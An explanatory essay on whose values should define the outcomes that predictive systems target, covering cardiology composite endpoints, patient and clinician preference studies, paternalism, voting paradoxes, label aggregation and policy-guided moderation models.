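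In a trial of the drug empagliflozin for heart failure, the main outcome was each patient's first event, either death from cardiovascular disease or a hospital stay for heart failure. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* reports 415 first events among 2,997 patients on the drug and 511 among 2,991 on a placebo. Hospital stays account for 93 of the 96 fewer events on the drug, and deaths for 3. The main analysis also left out 148 deaths, 32% of the total, because a hospital stay had already been counted as those patients' first event. The drug may well be worth taking to avoid a hospital stay, but a patient who heard only that it reduced "death or hospitalisation" could easily overestimate how many deaths it prevented.

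An analysis that counts only each patient's first event can rank a less serious outcome as worse than a more serious one. Reed and Gouda (2025), in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, note that such an analysis treats a patient who is hospitalized after three months as worse off than one who dies at any later time.

Patients do not regard these events as equal. Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues (2018), in *Are component endpoints equal?*, surveyed 160 Dutch patients who had just had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and 129 of them rejected equal weights. The patients saw sets of four possible complications and picked the worst and the least bad in each. From these choices the researchers calculated weights, with death within 24 hours set at 1:

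| Complication | Weight |
|---|---|
| Disabling stroke | 1.209 |
| Death within 24 hours | 1.000 |
| Disabling heart attack | 0.726 |
| Recurrent chest pain | 0.300 |
| Repeat bypass surgery | 0.119 |
| Minor heart attack | 0.027 |
| Minor stroke | 0.017 |
| Repeat artery-widening procedure | 0.008 |

Under these weights, about 125 repeat artery-widening procedures count as much as one death, whereas an unweighted composite counts one procedure the same as one death. The exact figures shouldn't be relied on heavily, since they come from people at one hospital who had been treated hours or days before.

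Researchers can avoid numerical weights by ranking the events. In one method, the *win ratio*, they compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient on the old one, first on the most serious event and then, if the two tie, on the next most serious. But a ranking is also an extreme value judgement because, as Reed and Gouda point out, no number of lesser events can outweigh a more serious one. A single mild heart attack, for example, counts for more than any number of repeat procedures.

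Clinicians usually supply the rankings, and theirs can differ from patients'. *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia* (2025) compares how 25 doctors and 20 patients ranked nine possible treatment outcomes. The two groups differed significantly on seven of them. Doctors ranked death, a hospital stay and mild breathlessness as worse than patients did, while patients were more troubled by nausea and by a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. The study is too small to establish the right ranking, but it suggests that a panel of doctors shouldn't stand in for patients.

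Some of this disagreement may be about facts. Reed and Gouda suggest that clinicians automatically consider what tends to follow an event, such as a higher risk of dying later, while some patients assume that people often recover fully from a disabling stroke. A survey can reduce such misunderstandings by describing what happens to a particular person after the event. If patients who understand the likely consequences still weigh an event differently from their doctors, the disagreement is about values.

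## Whose preferences the system should serve

Doctors and patients who agree on the facts can still disagree about how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, so anyone who builds a model for them has to decide whose judgment to use. The main candidates are the institution that pays for the system, the people it makes predictions about, the people they might harm, the professionals who run it, and the public. These groups would sometimes choose different targets.

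### Five groups with a claim

A system could serve the preferences of the institution that pays for it, which has to account for the money, often has a legal duty to prevent the outcome, and knows what it can do about it. But Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, warn that people can design an optimisation to serve "subjective or parochial interests". For example, Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, pays less to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. This gives hospitals a reason to predict readmission within 30 days. A patient would be just as unhappy to return on day 31, and may care more about whether she can still climb her stairs.

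An institution may also consult its customers but nobody else. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Amazon's facial recognition tool, Rekognition, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The ACLU got false matches, 40% of which involved people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for that task. Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by safety. Amazon had set its standard with the clients who would use the tool, while the ACLU wanted to protect anybody whose face the tool might scan.

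The person a prediction is about has to live with both the outcome and the intervention, and usually knows more about her own life than anyone else does. *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians* (Sathanapally, Sidhu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 24 studies of people with several long-term conditions and found mostly low agreement between patients and clinicians. Patients were guided by their experience of illness and wanted to keep functioning, while clinicians concentrated on longer-term risks. In a later British survey, *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions* (Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024), 884 patients gave a clear ranking of four outcomes. Staying alive came first for 44%, independence for 33%, less pain for 14% and relief from other symptoms for 10%. A model that predicts death suits patients who put staying alive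 first, but those who put independence first might prefer one that predicts when they will no longer be able to live at home.

When other people may also be in danger, the person's own preferences aren't enough to decide what the system should do. A man who beats his partner, for example, would presumably prefer a system that never flags him.

His partner has a strong claim, because she would suffer the harm without having chosen the risk. But if officials think only about possible victims, almost any risk can seem to justify locking someone up. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to compare the two harms by asking people to imagine being jailed and being the victim of a crime, and to say which was worse. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.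 Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims themselves.

In one study of the COMPAS risk tool, defendants in the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Arrests undercount offences, but even if only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, ten people would spend a month in jail for each offence prevented. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts implicitly give detainees' welfare less weight than victims'. Some people would defend this by saying that defendants are partly to blame for the risk, though that is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The survey was hypothetical and left out wider harms, such as fear in the neighbourhood, but the wider harms of crime would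 have to far exceed those of detention to close a tenfold gap.

The two sides would also choose different outcomes to predict. A possible victim wants to know whether the defendant will hurt somebody. The defendant would also want the court to predict how jail will affect him, such as whether he will lose his job. The usual pretrial tools don't predict these effects.

Professionals know from many cases what tends to follow, and they usually have less to gain personally. Their preferences can lead to more treatment than patients would choose. For example, doctors prescribe blood thinners to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, even though the drugs can cause bleeding. According to *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation*, guidelines recommend these drugs for more patients than would take them if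 patients' preferences alone decided. A clinic that followed the guidelines might therefore flag patients by their risk of stroke, while one that followed patients' preferences would subtract the risk of bleeding and flag fewer people.

Professionals don't have to live with the side effects, which is a drawback of using their preferences. But the results of patient surveys can differ widely, and professionals could argue that this makes them too unstable to build a system on. In *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, patients treated a disabling stroke as 16 times as important as a bleed that was not major but still needed attention. A result quoted in *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* implies that Japanese patients would accept only 2.2 such bleeds to avoid one disabling stroke, and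 Americans 6.3. This is a good argument against using one fixed ratio for all patients, but it doesn't show that doctors should supply the ratio, since they could ask each patient.

The public pays for many of these systems, and most people have no personal stake in a particular decision. They aren't always harsher than officials. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans Back Limiting Pretrial Detention, Expanding Release* (2018) reports strong support for jailing fewer people before trial. Health economists have debated for decades how much the public's preferences should count, because they measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a weight, usually between 0 (dead) and 1 (full health). NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, takes its weights from the public, while Sweden's equivalent agency for medicines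 prefers weights from people who have the condition.

Suppose the public gives life without the use of one's legs a weight of 0.5, and people who live that way give it 0.8. A hospital can afford one of two models. The first would prevent a spinal injury that would leave someone paralysed for ten years. The second would prevent a fatal infection in someone already paralysed, who would then live ten more years.

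| Weights from | Preventing the injury | Preventing the infection |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 5 | 5 |
| People with paralysis | 2 | 8 |

The two models are equally good by the public's weights, but the second is four times as good by the patients' weights. The public's weights may also be wrong. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains that healthy people tend to picture the shock of becoming disabled and overlook how people adapt.

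Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, examined the arguments in 82 papers on this question. They tentatively conclude that patients are the more accurate source because they know what the condition is like. Patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which counts against the common worry that they will exaggerate their poor health to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues also point out that the argument for asking the public because taxpayers fund care concerns who should control spending, not who can best judge life with an illness. For example, taxpayers can have a right to set the budget for wheelchairs without knowing what it is like to use one.

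### Which preferences count

Choosing a group doesn't settle which of its members' preferences to use. People sometimes want things because they have the facts wrong, because they have given up hoping for better, or because they dislike somebody. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to filter out such preferences.

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes *actual preferences*, which people show in what they choose and say, from *informed preferences*, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he doesn't know that only medicine A will work has an actual preference for B but an informed preference for A. Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive wish to wash one's hands all day.

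Harsanyi tests the idea of informed preferences on drug addiction. If a user decides after careful thought that she would be better off without the drug, her informed preference is to stop, even if she often gives in to the craving. If another user decides after equally careful thought to carry on, Harsanyi accepts that preference too. A clinic that followed this rule would try to predict relapse for the first user. For the second, it might predict overdose instead, since she does not want to avoid continued use.

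Religious belief is a harder test for the filter. A Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion because she thinks God forbids it. A doctor who thinks her religion is false could claim that she would accept the blood if she knew the truth, but she could reply that the doctor lacks the relevant information. Most hospitals would respect a competent adult's refusal, in effect treating her belief as a value rather than a factual mistake. Using the filter therefore requires judging which beliefs other people may correct, and assuming that a person's considered view has more authority than her impulses.

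*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people form in response to bad options. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum popularized the idea, and the usual example is a slave who has come to prefer slavery. If a survey of people in violent relationships found that many no longer minded being hit, few of us would tell the council to stop predicting assaults.

But a rule that discounted every adapted preference would also discount the judgement of the wheelchair user who says her life is good. Helgesson and colleagues quote Paul Menzel and others, who distinguish several kinds of adaptation. A cyclist who becomes paralysed may take up wheelchair sport, get better at using the abilities she still has, or come to care about different things. She may also deny how poor her health is, or simply expect less. It seems reasonable to trust her judgement in the first three cases and to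 be more careful in the last two. But we can only tell these cases apart if we already have some idea of what makes a life go well, and an outsider who merely pities her will get it wrong. One useful check is to offer her better options and see whether her view changes. For the person in the violent relationship, that could mean a safe place to live and some money.

Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what I do or get, from *external preferences*, about what other people do or get. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* summarises his argument that counting external preferences would count some people twice. If you and I both want to be rich, each wish should count once, but if my wish that you should be poor also counts, I have a say in your life as well as my own.

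Suppose residents ask the council to predict where teenagers will gather at night. Some want to sleep, which is a personal preference, while others think young people should be at home, which is an external one. Dworkin's filter keeps the personal preference and removes the external one. Critics doubt that people can always tell the two kinds apart. For example, a resident who says the gatherings "spoil the street" may be expressing either.

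Dworkin's filter is harder to apply to a baby left alone all weekend. It excludes external preferences, such as strangers' wish that somebody would help, and the baby can't express a preference. Dworkin could reply that the baby's own interest is enough and that the strangers' concern shouldn't add to it. This is a good reply, but it relies on an interest the baby hasn't expressed as a preference. The economist Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, except for its effect on the feelings of the person who has it. Both views rest on the value judgement that each person should count once, and for her own life.

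Harsanyi argued in the 1970s for excluding only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that morality rests on goodwill towards others, so it need not give weight to ill will. A stranger's kind wishes for someone would still count. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments in which people pay to make others worse off, and distinguishes this spite from punishing someone for breaking a social norm.

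The distinction is hard to apply to a woman who wants the man who assaulted her kept in jail before trial. Harsanyi's rule counts her wish to be safe but not a wish to see him suffer, and she may not know how much of each she feels. It is also hard to apply to a pupil who resents the mentoring places given to classmates who skipped lessons. A teacher might call this envy, while the pupil might say the school is rewarding bad behaviour. The council needs a view of what is fair before it can decide whether to exclude the pupil's complaint, so it can't get that view from Harsanyi's rule.

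### Preventing an outcome that the person accepts

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. People may still warn him, argue with him or beg him to stop. Mill did not apply this principle to children, so it doesn't forbid a council from keeping a 12-year-old in school.

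Mill allowed an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, he may cross.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. *Soft paternalism* permits interference with a dangerous choice only when the choice is not voluntary enough, for example because the person is confused, misinformed or under pressure, or briefly, to find out whether it is voluntary enough. *Hard paternalism* permits interference even when the choice is informed and free. Feinberg defended soft paternalism and thought a choice should have to be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is grave or permanent.

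Suppose a hospital's model gives two 82-year-olds the same 40% chance of a serious fall within a year if they go home. Ann understands the risk and prefers it to a care home. George has dementia and believes that his late wife will help him on the stairs. A hard paternalist might keep both from going home, but a soft paternalist could stop only George. Either could offer Ann a handrail. The model gives both patients the same score because it predicts falls, and its inputs don't include how well each of them understands the danger. Staff therefore have to talk to Ann before acting on the score, or they risk overriding her choice.

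Soft paternalism can also justify too much interference, since nobody's choices are perfectly informed. The review of stroke prevention calls patients' preferences a "potentially modifiable" explanation for undertreatment and advises doctors to educate patients about the risks. Education helps patients who overestimate the danger of bleeding, but a doctor who is sure that the drug is right may take every refusal as proof that the patient hasn't understood. One safeguard would be to test the understanding of patients who accept the drug as well as those who refuse it. If those who accept it understand no more than those who refuse, lack of understanding is a poor reason to override only the refusals.

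Seat belt laws are probably the best case for hard paternalism. Most people accept fines for adults who knowingly drive without a seat belt. Although a crash can also burden rescuers and taxpayers, many supporters of the law think that a moment's comfort isn't worth a life. That reasoning works when the interference is slight and the possible loss is enormous, but moving Ann into a care home would take away nearly everything she wants to protect.

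### Whether preferences should be the standard at all

Every filter so far starts from what people want and then corrects it, whereas *objective accounts of well-being* hold that things such as health, friendship, knowledge and freedom are good for a person whether or not she wants them. On this view, slavery is bad for even a contented slave, and nobody needs to work out what he would want if he knew more. Objective accounts also suit child protection, since a newborn has no preferences about vaccination or learning to read.

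A different objection is that if people have a right not to be jailed for something they haven't done, it doesn't matter how many frightened neighbours want them in jail. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people reject any detention of a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. They would find detention no more acceptable if a court had to jail only two people to prevent one assault. Someone who only adds up preferences has difficulty explaining why such a right shouldn't give way when enough people want it to.

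Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the usual approach to making AI systems act in line with human values "preferentist" because it represents values as preferences and tries to satisfy them. They first object that a preference only ranks options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. Suppose two mothers would both prefer a home visit from a mentor to one from a police officer, one because she is afraid of the police and the other because she is worried about gossip. If the council offers to send the officer in plain clothes, only the second mother is likely to change her mind, and nobody could have predicted that from the rankings.

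They also argue that some values can't be traded off on one scale. A person may be unable to say whether it is better to stay in a democracy and risk poverty or to move to a secure country without political freedom, even if she doesn't think the two are equally good. The British survey of patients offers some support, since 64% of its 2,454 respondents either gave two outcomes the same score or left one out. Some may have been careless, but the median scores for staying alive and for independence were 98 and 97 out of 100, so many people seem to have been unwilling to trade one for the other.

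Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to serve them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. A survey could show fewer pupils wanting to leave a school because it had taught them a trade, or because it had convinced them that they would fail anywhere else.

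Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should use standards suited to a system's role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. What people say they want would then be evidence about the standard. For the hospital's fall model, the standard could be a good nurse, who would explain the risk, accept Ann's refusal, and watch George more closely. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences at all, because even coherent ones often lead societies into dysfunction. But people disagree about what dysfunction is, so this view also needs a standard for judging it.

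A defender of preferences can reply that departing from what people want needs justification. Somebody has to decide which goods are objective, and officials have often been confident about what was good for people when those people knew better. It is also odd to tell a woman that something is good for her if she wouldn't care about it even after understanding and experiencing it. Appealing to informed preferences can answer many of the standard counterexamples, since most contented slaves would presumably want freedom if they had known it. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal relies on agreement, and people can hardly agree to a standard without preferring it to the alternatives.

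Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a view of agreement in which people must justify a standard to each other with reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. This is more demanding than finding out what each person likes. However, people can disagree about which objections are reasonable, so a council that adopts this approach will still have to argue about values.

Requiring a warrant is also a value judgement, because it gives people authority over their own lives. It is attractive for preventive systems because their designers rarely know the people they flag. Harm to somebody else may be a sufficient warrant, as may a serious misunderstanding, another person's right, or the fact that a newborn has no views to consult. The warrant should be stronger when the intervention is harder to refuse or undo. A council needs only a very weak warrant to offer a pupil a mentor whom the pupil can turn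 down, but an agency needs a very strong one to take a child from her parents.

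## Designing a system when people disagree about the outcome

A council that has decided whose preferences to serve will probably find that those people disagree. Teachers, parents and shopkeepers may all deserve a say in the youth programme but want it to prevent different things. The town has only 100 places, so the council has to combine their opinions into one list. How it should do that depends on what they disagree about.

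### Four kinds of disagreement

| Disagreement about | Example from the town | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether early leavers usually find work | Tracing past leavers |
| Meaning | Whether starting an apprenticeship counts as "leaving early" | A written rule |
| Values | Whether leaving school for a job is bad at all | Discussion, a fair way of choosing, or a different outcome that both sides call bad |
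| Weights | Whether a self-harm admission is twice or ten times as bad as an arrest | Finding out which weights change the list, then bargaining over those |

A council that mistakes a dispute about values for one about facts may spend years commissioning studies that change nobody's mind. If a council puts a factual question to a vote, the majority may choose a false answer.

People can also seem to disagree about values when they have only understood a question differently. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, asked parents and social-work students whether a fair algorithm should label equal shares of different groups as high risk. Some participants thought this meant whether equal shares would be enough to make the algorithm fair. Others thought it meant whether fairness required equal shares, or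 whether anyone should force the algorithm to produce them. Two people with the same view could therefore give opposite answers.

The purpose of a label can also change how people apply it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. People were less willing to say that somebody had broken a rule than to say that the clothes had the relevant features. If teachers label pupils as "disruptive" for a research project and the council later uses the labels to send police officers, the teachers might have answered differently had they been asked whether police were needed.

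### How much people disagree

Cheng and colleagues showed 14 pairs of synthetic hotline reports to four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had worked as social workers. For each pair, participants could put one report first or give both the same priority. All 12 agreed on only one pair, where they put the more serious allegation first. On three pairs, no answer got more than half the votes. In one of these, the reports differed only in the child's age, and six people put the younger child first while five gave both the same priority. The parents' answers did not clearly differ from the students', so consulting only one of the two groups would not have avoided this disagreement. The study is too small to show how common each opinion is.

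Experts disagree too. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance. If two clinicians each called 80% of responses desirable, and their judgements were unrelated, they would still agree 68% of the time.

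In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists used the same detailed instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rating scales, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.4 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. It was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different approaches to treatment. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that clearer instructions would not remove the disagreement. Because it had only three raters, the study shows that experts can disagree this much, but not that they usually do.

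All three psychiatrists would presumably call suicide a bad outcome, but they disagreed about what counts as a good response to a suicidal person. That partly depends on how much risk to accept and how directive to be. A council can likewise agree that an outcome is bad but disagree about the intervention.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose teachers, parents and shopkeepers each have a third of the votes on which outcome the youth programme should target. Teachers rank self-harm last because they think the health service already deals with it.

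| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Leaving early | Arrest | Self-harm |
| Parents | Self-harm | Leaving early | Arrest |
| Shopkeepers | Arrest | Self-harm | Leaving early |

Teachers and parents prefer leaving early to arrest, so leaving early wins that vote by two to one. Teachers and shopkeepers prefer arrest to self-harm, so arrest wins by the same margin. But parents and shopkeepers prefer self-harm to leaving early, so self-harm wins the third vote. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever outcome the council picks, two thirds of the voters would prefer a different one.

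If the council votes between two outcomes and then between the winner and the third, the outcome introduced last will always win. The person who sets the agenda can therefore choose the result without breaking any rule.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this sort. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

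- It gives a consistent group ranking, without cycles, for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The theorem shows that no rule works for *every* combination of rankings, not that every group decision about values is arbitrary. Many real combinations cause no trouble. For example, the council might vote on how many pupils to flag. If each voter has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite will beat every alternative.

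The council can also give up one of the conditions. The *Borda count*, which gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, never produces a cycle, but it breaks the third condition. Suppose three of five councillors rank leaving early first, self-harm second and arrest third, while the other two rank self-harm first, arrest second and leaving early third. Self-harm wins with seven points, against six for leaving early and two for arrest. If the council drops arrest from the ballot, leaving early beats self-harm by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. It is debatable whether this is a serious fault, because the points may contain useful information about how strongly people feel, or may only reflect which options somebody put on the ballot.

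Arrow's theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings. If they say how much worse one outcome is than another, the council can add up the numbers and avoid a cycle. But the council must then assume that "ten times as bad" means the same to a parent as to a shopkeeper, and people who care about the result have a reason to exaggerate.

### Majority labels and averaged preferences

Most developers of systems trained on human judgements have several people label each case, keep the most common answer, and train the model to predict it. This works well against careless mistakes. If three people each mislabel 10% of cases at random, the majority label will be wrong in only 2.8%.

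Majority voting on labels works badly when people disagree on principle. Suppose 60% of labellers think a smack is abuse and 40% think it isn't. With enough labellers per case, nearly every smack will be labelled "abuse", and a model trained on those labels won't reflect the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues point out that developers often treat a label far from the average as a sign of bias, though the labeller may know more about the case than the others. For example, a labeller who grew up in the community that a comment insults may recognise an insult that others miss.

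Developers can instead average how much weight people give to each consideration. In the Moral Machine, an online study, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers proposed estimating the weight each person gave to features such as age, then having the car use the average weights. A council could likewise average residents' weights for the three outcomes.

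Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this method for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. A minority making up 30% of the population might expect to win 30% of the disputed choices. Even if everybody is honest, their formulas give it less:

| Share of choices on which the groups agree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
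|---|---|
| Two thirds | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| A third | 21% |
| A sixth | 13% |

If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, only the direction of the average arrow affects which option wins. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the average and hardly turns it. The minority therefore wins the smallest share of disputes when it disagrees most with the majority.

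The result is worse if people report their weights strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average match its own true preferences exactly. If the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No equilibrium exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. Feffer and colleagues also argue, informally, that members of a group don't need to conspire if they know the size of each group and which way the average leans. Residents who fill in a single council survey probably won't know this, so the result for honest reports may better predict what would happen in the town.

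Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another method is to pick one person at random and use that person's preferences. This also gives people no reason to lie, and a minority of 30% has a 30% chance of winning. But few people would accept a child-protection policy that depended on a random draw.

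### Simulated juries and ranges of judgement

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) suggest modelling each labeller separately and then choosing whose judgement to use. They used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, labellers disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

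The model learns from the comment, the labeller's groups (such as race, gender and politics) and the labeller's past ratings. The person running the system then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The model draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, averages the ratings within each jury, and returns the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

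These predictions differed from individuals' actual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everybody. Using only a person's groups reduced the error to 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how people differ from others in the same groups. The standard model was also less accurate for Black labellers (1.12) than for White ones (0.87). The new model narrowed this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.60.

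In a trial with online moderators, 16 usable juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data implied. Using these juries changed about 14% of decisions, mostly on comments the labellers had disagreed on. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the trial can't show that the new decisions are better because there is no agreed standard to check them against.

Whoever chooses the jury has great power and could leave out the people a decision affects most. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the jury's make-up. They also warn that a company might blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for, and that labellers may have to disclose private facts such as their sexuality. The simulated jurors never meet, and their votes only repeat the pattern of people's past ratings, so they can't change in response to an argument as a real juror's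 vote can.

A jury could help the town decide whether a file describes neglect, if people from the relevant groups had labelled enough files. It couldn't predict whether a pupil will be arrested next year.

A developer who doesn't want to choose a jury can train a model to predict how opinions are distributed, for example that 60% of people would call a report neglect and 40% would not. An average would lose this information. If one psychiatrist rates a response 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 suggests that the response is mediocre, which neither psychiatrist believes. The developer could also use the predicted split to send divisive cases to a person for review.

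But an agency must still decide whether to visit the family. If it visits whenever more than half would say "neglect", it has gone back to majority rule. Gordon and colleagues add that a percentage doesn't show who disagrees or why, and the 40% might include nearly everybody from the family's community. Caseworkers could also mistake a 60% share of opinion for a 60% chance that something will happen.

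### Combining several defensible targets

Rather than settle on one outcome, the council could train a model for each and combine the predictions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues put the predictions on a common scale and then calculate

combined score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + α_Kŷ_K

where K is the number of outcomes, ŷ₁ is the predicted value of the first, and α₁ is its weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. For each person, a computer then searches for the weights that give the highest and the lowest possible rank. Some people will be selected under every weighting and others under none, and the choice of weights matters only for the rest.

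Pupils who come second on everything may do well under this method. Suppose one place remains, and three pupils have these scores on a common scale:

| | Leaving early | Self-harm | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil F | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pupil G | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pupil H | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

H gets the place if the council weights the two outcomes equally, but not if it uses either outcome alone. Comparing the separate lists for each outcome would therefore miss some of the pupils whose places depend on the weights.

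In the hospital data that Watson-Daniels and colleagues used, changing the weights on the outcomes could change the decision for nearly 5% of cases. Switching between almost equally accurate models of a single outcome changed the decision for only about 1–2%, so the choice of outcome mattered more than the choice of model. They found that the weights that selected the most Black patients were 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for chronic illnesses. A model with these weights still identified patients with high costs and many illnesses reasonably well.

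That flexibility helps a council trying to satisfy several groups, but it also lets people get a result they wanted beforehand. How the analyst puts the predictions on a common scale can also change the ranking. The method works best when people disagree about how much weight to give each outcome. A resident who thinks leaving school for a job is perfectly good won't be satisfied if the system only gives it a smaller weight.

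Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that if very few people are selected under every weighting, an organisation should think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all.

### Writing the definition down

Language models can instead let the user define the bad outcome in words each time the system runs. In *AdaGuard* (2026), the system receives a message and a list of policies, and checks whether the message complies with each one. The list can change with every request, so the model has to apply policies that were not in its training data. OpenAI also uses written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define good and bad responses in sensitive conversations.

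When a model takes its definition of a bad outcome from a written policy, communities that disagree can each use their own definition. A Scottish agency could tell the model that smacking is assault, an English agency could give it the English rule, and neither would need to retrain it. Residents can also read the policy and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with thousands of old labels.

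*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such policies, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. When the models had only short definitions of each kind of harmful post, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. With detailed rules and exceptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and were more accurate.

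On randomly chosen posts, the best model caught 67% of the harmful ones, while Bluesky's own system caught 12%. But about 45% of the posts the model flagged were harmless by the researchers' standard, while none of the posts flagged by Bluesky's system were. Majumdar and colleagues rate the model higher on a score that combines both kinds of error. A platform that cared mainly about not censoring harmless posts might still prefer Bluesky's system.

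People can still disagree about how to read a written policy. Two models given the same 177 rules usually produced the same answer, but when their answers differed, they tended to apply different rules. For example, one would label a post rude under the definition of rudeness, while the other would label it safe under an exception. A council should therefore test a policy on borderline cases and rewrite the parts that the models apply differently.

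The details of a definition matter, and they take work to write. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) compares policies written by people with policies an AI system drafted from a short description. The human-written policies gave the best results overall. Summarising the AI drafts made moderation slightly less accurate in two of four areas, possibly because the summaries dropped rare qualifications that decide borderline cases. Similarly, a council that cut its definition of neglect to one page so people would read it could lose the sentence about religious fasts.

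This method suits outcomes that a reader can recognise in a text. Whether a caller's report describes neglect depends partly on how neglect is defined, but the council can't learn from a policy whether a pupil will leave school next year. To forecast an event, it still needs past cases with known outcomes, but it could have a model relabel old case files under each rival definition and then compare the resulting forecasts.

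### Predicting only what everyone calls bad

The council might avoid much of the argument by restricting the system to outcomes that every side wants to prevent. It would ask each group to list the outcomes it considers bad, keep only those on every list, and check that the groups mean the same thing by them. Few people would object to preventing a pupil's death or permanent injury.

Predicting an outcome that every group condemns is a good choice when the intervention is coercive and so needs a strong justification. But such outcomes tend to be extreme and therefore rare. Allegheny County, for example, had too few deaths and near-deaths to train a model. A more common event could serve as a proxy, but the groups may then disagree about the proxy.

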